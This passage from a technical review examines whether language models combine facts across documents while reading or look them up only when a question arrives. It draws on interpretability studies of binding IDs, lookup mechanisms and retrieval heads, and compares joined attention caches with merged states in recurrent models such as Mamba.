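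The same success supports the strong form only if the model works the same way with a joined cache as with full prefill. In a joined cache, information from Document 1 can't reach the question through Document 2. If the model still answers correctly, the direct route from Document 1 to the question must be sufficient, but the model may still rely mostly on the indirect route in full prefill. The attention measurements also give little reason to assume that the model works the same way in both cases, since joining the caches often shifts the question's attention to the last document.

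Failures don't settle the matter either. Repeated sinks can ruin an answer even in a model that never combines documents early.

A better test would change what Document 2 was exposed to without encoding the documents separately. Suppose a model processes *Ada Rossi lives in Milan*, followed by a document that reads *Turin lies on the Po and Milan on the Olona*. The researcher keeps the second document's cache but replaces the first document's with the cache for *Ada Rossi lives in Turin*, then asks which river crosses Ada's town. A model that relies on late lookup should find Turin and answer with the Po, while one that had already marked the Olona as Ada's river should tend to answer with the Olona. Because the cache has a single sink and correct positions, the result can't be due to extra sinks or position errors.

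### Labels that tie a name to a fact

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran something close to this test with unrelated facts. They told language models that one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of the two people lives in. To answer, a model has to track which country goes with which person.

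They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, a *binding ID*. The internal vector for attribute $a$ in pair $k$ is then a sum of two parts, and so is the vector for entity $e$:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k),\qquad \Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k)$$

The $f$ terms represent the country or person, and the $b$ terms represent the label. When the question names a person, the model looks for the country with the matching label.

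To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels and used it to swap the labels of the two countries in LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the labels of the people had the same effect, and swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

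In another experiment, the researchers replaced the internal vectors for the first country with those for a different country from another prompt. The model then gave the new country's capital for the first person and still answered correctly for the second. This supports the weak form, since vectors computed in one context worked in another. It also supports the strong form for unrelated facts, because the researchers left all later vectors unchanged. The model had computed those vectors after reading the original country, but any traces of that country in them did not affect the answers. Similarly, in the Kamera experiments, traces of a dropped video segment barely changed the predictions of two of the three models.

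However, some preparation happens during reading. The second pair gets its label because another pair came before it, so the label depends on earlier text even if it carries no information about that text's content.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model combined content early. They listed answer options such as "A: Negative" before a film review and asked a 13-billion-parameter model to classify the review by letter. They then replaced only the vectors at the end of each option with those from a prompt in which the letters were swapped. This changed nearly all the answers, although the tokens at those positions were the same in both prompts. The model had evidently stored each letter with its option while reading. Encoding documents separately would prevent this if one document held the letters and another held the options.

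### Finding a fact by its place in the order

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied the question's role in the lookup. The prompts listed facts such as who eats which dish. Zhou measured how the vector at the prompt's last token changed when the question switched from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many lists. When the model is asked about the first fact of a new list, adding the average change from fact 1 to fact 2 to the last token's vector should make it answer with the second fact.

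Across all twelve possible switches among four facts, this produced the intended answer in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did. The names in the question mattered less at this stage than the order of the facts. When one sentence had two subjects, so that the third person named belonged to the second fact, the question's vector was closer to the usual one for second facts in at least 96% of cases.

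Zhou also replaced the question's vector with one from another list, where the question was about a fact at a different position. In 81% of cases, Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the fact at that position in its own list. The vector at that layer therefore contained the position of the answer rather than the answer. In later layers it contained the answer's content, and transplanting it began to carry over words from the other list.

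This is good evidence that models retrieve a fact's content late, at least from short lists. But it can't show whether a model combines related facts early, because the facts in these lists were unrelated.

Indirect evidence suggests that early combining may be hard for some models. *Turin* in Document 2 would have to represent its links to both Ada and the Po. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), open-source models struggle to represent two such relationships on one token, while frontier models can.

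### Lookup by position, name or pointer

Order alone doesn't explain how models search longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three mechanisms, and their experiment shows how to tell them apart. The original prompt states four facts in this order:

- Ann loves ale.
- Joe loves jam.
- Pete loves pie.
- Tim loves tea.

A second prompt pairs some of the names and foods differently, with *Ann loves pie* as its second fact, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers insert the vector from the end of this prompt into the original one, which asks about Tim. The answer then depends on what the vector contains:

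- With the *positional* mechanism, it contains a place in the order. The second fact of the original list gives *jam*.
- With the *lexical* mechanism, it contains the name in the question. In the original list, Ann goes with *ale*.
- With the *reflexive* mechanism, it contains a pointer to the answer itself, which leads to *pie*.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 20 facts. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle, it often led to a neighbouring fact, and it accounted for only about 20% of the outcomes in Gemma-2-2B. The other two mechanisms made up for this. A mathematical mixture of all three reproduced Gemma-2-2B's distribution of answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all the facts as equally likely.

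The lexical and reflexive mechanisms should still work with separate encoding if a name and its fact are in the same document, because the model connects them within that document. The positional mechanism is more likely to fail, since the count of earlier facts restarts with every document.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies a set of attention heads, called *retrieval heads*, that copy information from anywhere in a long input. Researchers find them by hiding a short sentence among irrelevant passages and asking the model about it. A head's score depends on how often it copies from the hidden sentence while the model generates its answer (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026).

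Retrieval heads are consistent with attention looking things up only when the question arrives. But the test used to identify them can't show whether the model combines information across passages earlier, because the hidden sentence is unrelated to the passages around it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also objects that the test's score counts only literal copying, so it may miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason.

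### What happens when documents share the same labels?

If models label facts by order of appearance, separately encoded documents should reuse the same labels. Take two documents with two facts each:

| Fact | Label in full prefill | Label in a joined cache |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1: Alice lives in Rome | 1 | 1 |
| Document 1: Carl lives in Kyiv | 2 | 2 |
| Document 2: Bob lives in Oslo | 3 | 1 |
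| Document 2: Dora lives in Lima | 4 | 2 |

A model that uses only these labels would answer where Bob lives by looking for a city with the same label as Bob. In full prefill, only Oslo shares Bob's label, 3. In the joined cache, Rome and Oslo both have label 1, so the model would have to guess. With $n$ documents of this kind, it would be right $1/n$ of the time.

Position re-encoding shouldn't prevent the collision, because these labels don't depend on token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt used the same kind of rotation to swap the apparent positions of the two people, and later of the two countries, the model still paired them correctly. Zhou found that the labels number the facts rather than the tokens, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B. They also stay the same when more facts follow, so processing the question later would not change them. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding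 in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea of ordered labels by showing that a simple statistical model could recover the order of entities and relations from Llama-3-8B's internal vectors.

The prediction is an inference, because none of these experiments used separately encoded documents. In the closest test, another experiment by Feng and Steinhardt, they gave both pairs in one prompt the same label. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs, and recovered when they moved the labels far enough apart.

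Real joined caches don't fail this badly. The 95% recall with two pieces would be impossible if the model had only order labels to use. Most lookups probably succeed because the model can use the names in the question through the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The labels may also differ for reasons other than order. *Slot Machines* notes that in Feng and Steinhardt's work, the label on *food* depended partly on whether Alice prepares or consumes it. Labels should therefore collide less across documents that state different kinds of facts than across similar biographies.

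Collisions could still do harm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely most on position for the first facts in a list. If each document in a joined cache contains one or two facts, every fact is near the beginning of its own list, so the positional mechanism would be strongest where its labels are ambiguous.

The model's errors would show whether this happens. Suppose five documents contain four similar facts each, and the model wrongly answers with a fact from another document. If a fact's position in its document had no effect, about a quarter of these wrong answers would come from the same position as the right one, whereas most should if colliding labels cause the errors. Peng and colleagues found that wrong answers often contain names from similar passages, but did not report where in the passages the names were. Colliding labels could explain these errors, but so could ordinary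 competition between similar passages.

#### Some models should suffer more than others

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the analysis of the three mechanisms on 22 models. Thirteen of them, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, use rotary encoding the same way in every layer. The other nine, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary the position encoding between layers. Position was the leading mechanism in all of the first thirteen and none of the other nine. Among lookups that one of the three mechanisms explained, position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4.

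They also compared three small models that differed only in attention and position encoding. Limiting half the layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the role of position. When the researchers also removed rotary encoding from the remaining layers, the ratio of positional to other lookups fell from 0.30 to 0.14 in models trained on 16,000-token inputs. This design was better at finding several targets and answering questions, but worse at telling similar keys apart.

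So colliding labels should hurt Qwen3 more than Gemma 4, while similar documents might cause Gemma 4 more trouble. One result fits the prediction about colliding labels. After training with separately encoded documents, Pan and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model still lost far more on multi-value retrieval than their Gemma4-12B model. But the Gemma model is three times as large, and most of its layers attend only to nearby text even in full prefill, so separate encoding removes less of its attention between documents.

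If collisions matter, a server might be able to correct them. Because a label is roughly a vector added to the rest of the model's internal vector, the server could add an offset to each document's keys and values when it joins the caches, much as it rotates keys to new positions. The correction would be approximate, since models rescale their internal vectors before computing keys and values. The server would also need to estimate how many facts came earlier.

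### Are keys addresses and values contents?

Late lookup suggests that keys help a question token find the right place and values supply the content there. If these were the only things that mattered, correcting only the keys of a joined cache should repair most of the damage, because the question tokens would find the right places and the values there would already hold each document's own content.

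The earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues tests this by combining keys from a full prefill with separately computed values. A real server could not obtain those keys without running the full prefill that separate caching is meant to avoid. Even with this advantage, the combination did not always beat their simpler fixes outside language modelling. They conclude that values also play an important role in encoding context.

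One reason may be that values, like keys, contain the labels used for lookup. In the binding-ID account, answering a question about Bob takes two steps. A question token first attends to *Bob* and receives his label through the value. A later layer then searches the keys for the city with the same label. In the mixed cache, Bob's separately computed value would contain label 1, but the key for Oslo, taken from full prefill, would contain label 3. The only city key with label 1 belongs to Rome, so the lookup would point to the wrong city, whereas in the ordinary joined cache it is only ambiguous. This is also an inference, and one could check it by counting how often such a mixed cache leads to answers from the first document.

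Attention sinks might explain why the reverse combination, which pairs separately computed keys with values from full prefill, did so much worse. Mismatched labels alone wouldn't explain it. The separately computed keys still make the first token of every document a sink, but in full prefill most of those tokens are ordinary words with ordinary values. Heads that normally use a sink to add almost nothing would then add the content of an arbitrary word. This could also explain why correcting only the values failed in the CacheRepair experiments.

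So the test doesn't refute late lookup, but it counts against treating keys and values as separable parts. The model computes both from the same vector, and the value it retrieves in one layer helps determine which keys it matches in the next.

### Other reasons why a joined cache might work

Some of the apparent success may not involve looking anything up, because models know many answers to popular question sets from training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 4,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45% of questions correctly whether the text was in 32 or 64 pieces. But it found only 0.3% of the hidden values, which it could not have known from training, with 32 pieces and none with 64. Since the question score stayed level even though retrieval had collapsed, the correct answers seem to have come from memory.

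Yet the model's memory doesn't guarantee a score of 45%, because the score was only 26.75% with 16,000 tokens in 64 pieces. Either some of the 45% came from the documents, or a long joined cache also disrupts what the model would have remembered. Peng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by excluding questions that the model could answer without documents. The model still answered some of the remaining questions correctly, which supports the weak form of the claim.

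The partial success may also come from redundant evidence. A search for a well-known fact often returns several passages that state it, and a question meant to require two documents may be answerable from one. In such cases the model doesn't need to combine documents, either before or after the question arrives. On HotpotQA, the single best document gave Llama-3.1-8B about three quarters of its full-prefill score. Success is evidence about lookup at question time only when each fact appears once and the answer requires several of them.

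Separate encoding may also be closer to what models do in training than it seems. Developers commonly pack short, unrelated texts into one long training sequence. If later texts can attend to earlier ones, the model learns to ignore most of the earlier text. If a mask separates the texts, the model processes each one as though nothing came before it. In both cases, it gets practice producing keys and values that don't depend on unrelated neighbours.

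Training on packed texts would explain the weak form without supporting the strong one, because a model can learn to ignore unrelated text and still combine related documents as it reads. Packing also wouldn't prepare a model for the question's part of the task, which is to attend to several separately encoded texts at once. Models get no practice at this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they don't encounter parallel contexts in training. Comparing two models trained on the same packed texts, one with attention masked between texts and one without the mask, would show how much packing contributes.

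### Success after fine-tuning

The highest scores with joined caches come from fine-tuned models, and they are the weakest evidence of how the original models work. Fine-tuning took Qwen3-4B from near-total failure on 2WikiMultihopQA to about 90% of its original full-prefill score, which shows that a transformer can answer most of those questions without any attention between documents. But the original Qwen3-4B may work differently in full prefill, since fine-tuning changed the weights and may have taught the model a new method.

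The same architecture can use different methods at different points in training. Zhou examined checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. After 5 billion training tokens, the model organised questions as if by the person's name. By 42 billion tokens, it organised them by the order of the facts.

Methods that train less are more informative about the original model. KV Packet, for example, recovers most of the loss on some tasks without changing any of the model's weights, so the original model must already be able to look up and combine facts once the question arrives, if it gets suitable caches. This ability might carry over to fully fine-tuned models, since chat models and other derivatives were found to use the same retrieval heads as their base models. But even if a frozen model can combine facts this way from separate caches,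 that doesn't prove it does so under full prefill, where it can also combine them while processing the documents.

The accuracy still lost after training is easier to interpret. Pan and colleagues improved their trained model's results on 2WikiMultihopQA by letting a few well-chosen tokens attend to earlier documents. If lookup after the question arrives were always enough, a well-trained model should gain nothing from attention between documents. Training may have been incomplete, but the result is at least a reason to doubt that models can postpone all combining of information until the question arrives without losing accuracy.

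### Models that cannot go back to the documents

Recurrent language models offer a useful contrast because they can't postpone as much. They process a text token by token and summarise everything so far in a state of fixed size. In the state space models that *PICASO* uses, a layer updates its state $x$ with each input $u$ and computes an output $y$ from it:

$$x_t=A(u_t)\,x_{t-1}+B(u_t)\,u_t,\qquad y_t=C(u_t)\,x_t+D\,u_t$$

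The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old state remains, and $B$ determines how the new input enters. The question can still affect what the model reads from the state through $C$. But $A$ and $B$ have already determined what the state keeps from a document by the time the model receives the question, whereas an attention cache keeps an entry for every token.

A server can't place two such states side by side, because the model has room for only one. Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025), in *PICASO*, derive a way to merge them. If $x(D)$ is the state after processing document $D$ alone and $A(D)$ is the product of its $A$ matrices, then

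$$x(D_1D_2)=A(D_2)\,x(D_1)+x(D_2)$$

The server therefore needs to store $A(D)$ along with each state. Suppose Document 1 has state 5 and $A$ value 0.5, and Document 2 has state 3 and $A$ value 0.2. Reading Document 1 first gives $0.2\times5+3=4$, and reading Document 2 first gives $0.5\times3+5=6.5$. The most recent document keeps its full weight, so PICASO averages over different orders, which gives 5.25 here.

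The formula is exact for a single layer. In a deeper model it is only an approximation, because the inputs to the upper layers depend on earlier documents, as they do with attention.

Liu and colleagues tested this with Mamba-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on MSMARCO, a set of search queries with passages and answers. The scores are prediction losses on the answers, so lower is better:

| Model | No passages | One sequence | Plain average of states | Merged in one order | PICASO |
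|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.42 | 1.42 | 2.04 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Fine-tuned on merged states | 1.79 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

PICASO kept 90% of the passages' benefit without training and all of it after fine-tuning, while a plain average of their states kept only 38% and 52%. The benefit was measured by the loss on whole answers, and many of the queries need only one passage, so the results don't show that the model can follow a chain of facts using a merged state.

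A model that discards most of a document's detail before the question arrives can also use documents that it processed separately. This ability therefore isn't unique to attention, and the success of joined caches is weak evidence for any theory about attention in particular.

Multi-hop questions are harder for merged states. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (Jafari, Bergen et al., 2025) averaged states from Mamba2-8B on HotpotQA. Without extra training, the model's exact-match score with two documents was 15.4% when it read them in one sequence and 8.7% when their states were averaged. With five documents, the scores were 8.5% and 2.6%. After training on averaged states, the model reached 55.8% with two documents and 47.8% with five. Much of that gain must come from learning the task, since the original model did badly even when it read the documents in one sequence.

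Their results also suggest that reading is easier to adapt in recurrent models than in attention models. Training only the part that uses the merged state gave 51.8% with two documents, close to the 55.8% from also training the encoding. For attention caches, Pan and colleagues found that training only the reading helped far less than training only the encoding. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and baselines differ.

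A fixed-size state also limits how many documents can share it. On a 4,000-token retrieval task, a model that Jafari and colleagues trained with eight segments found 83.6% of the values when the text was split into eight segments, but only 15.75% when it was split into 32. The model trained on undivided text found 85.8%.

When Jafari and colleagues averaged the KV caches of Llama 3 8B instead of concatenating them, the results were poor. Averaging blends entries for unrelated tokens, so a question token can no longer attend to one without the others. Separately computed caches work with attention only while their entries remain separate. Models that mix attention with fixed-state layers, such as Kimi K3, would need entries concatenated in the attention layers and states merged in the fixed-state layers. Liu and colleagues leave that combination to future work.
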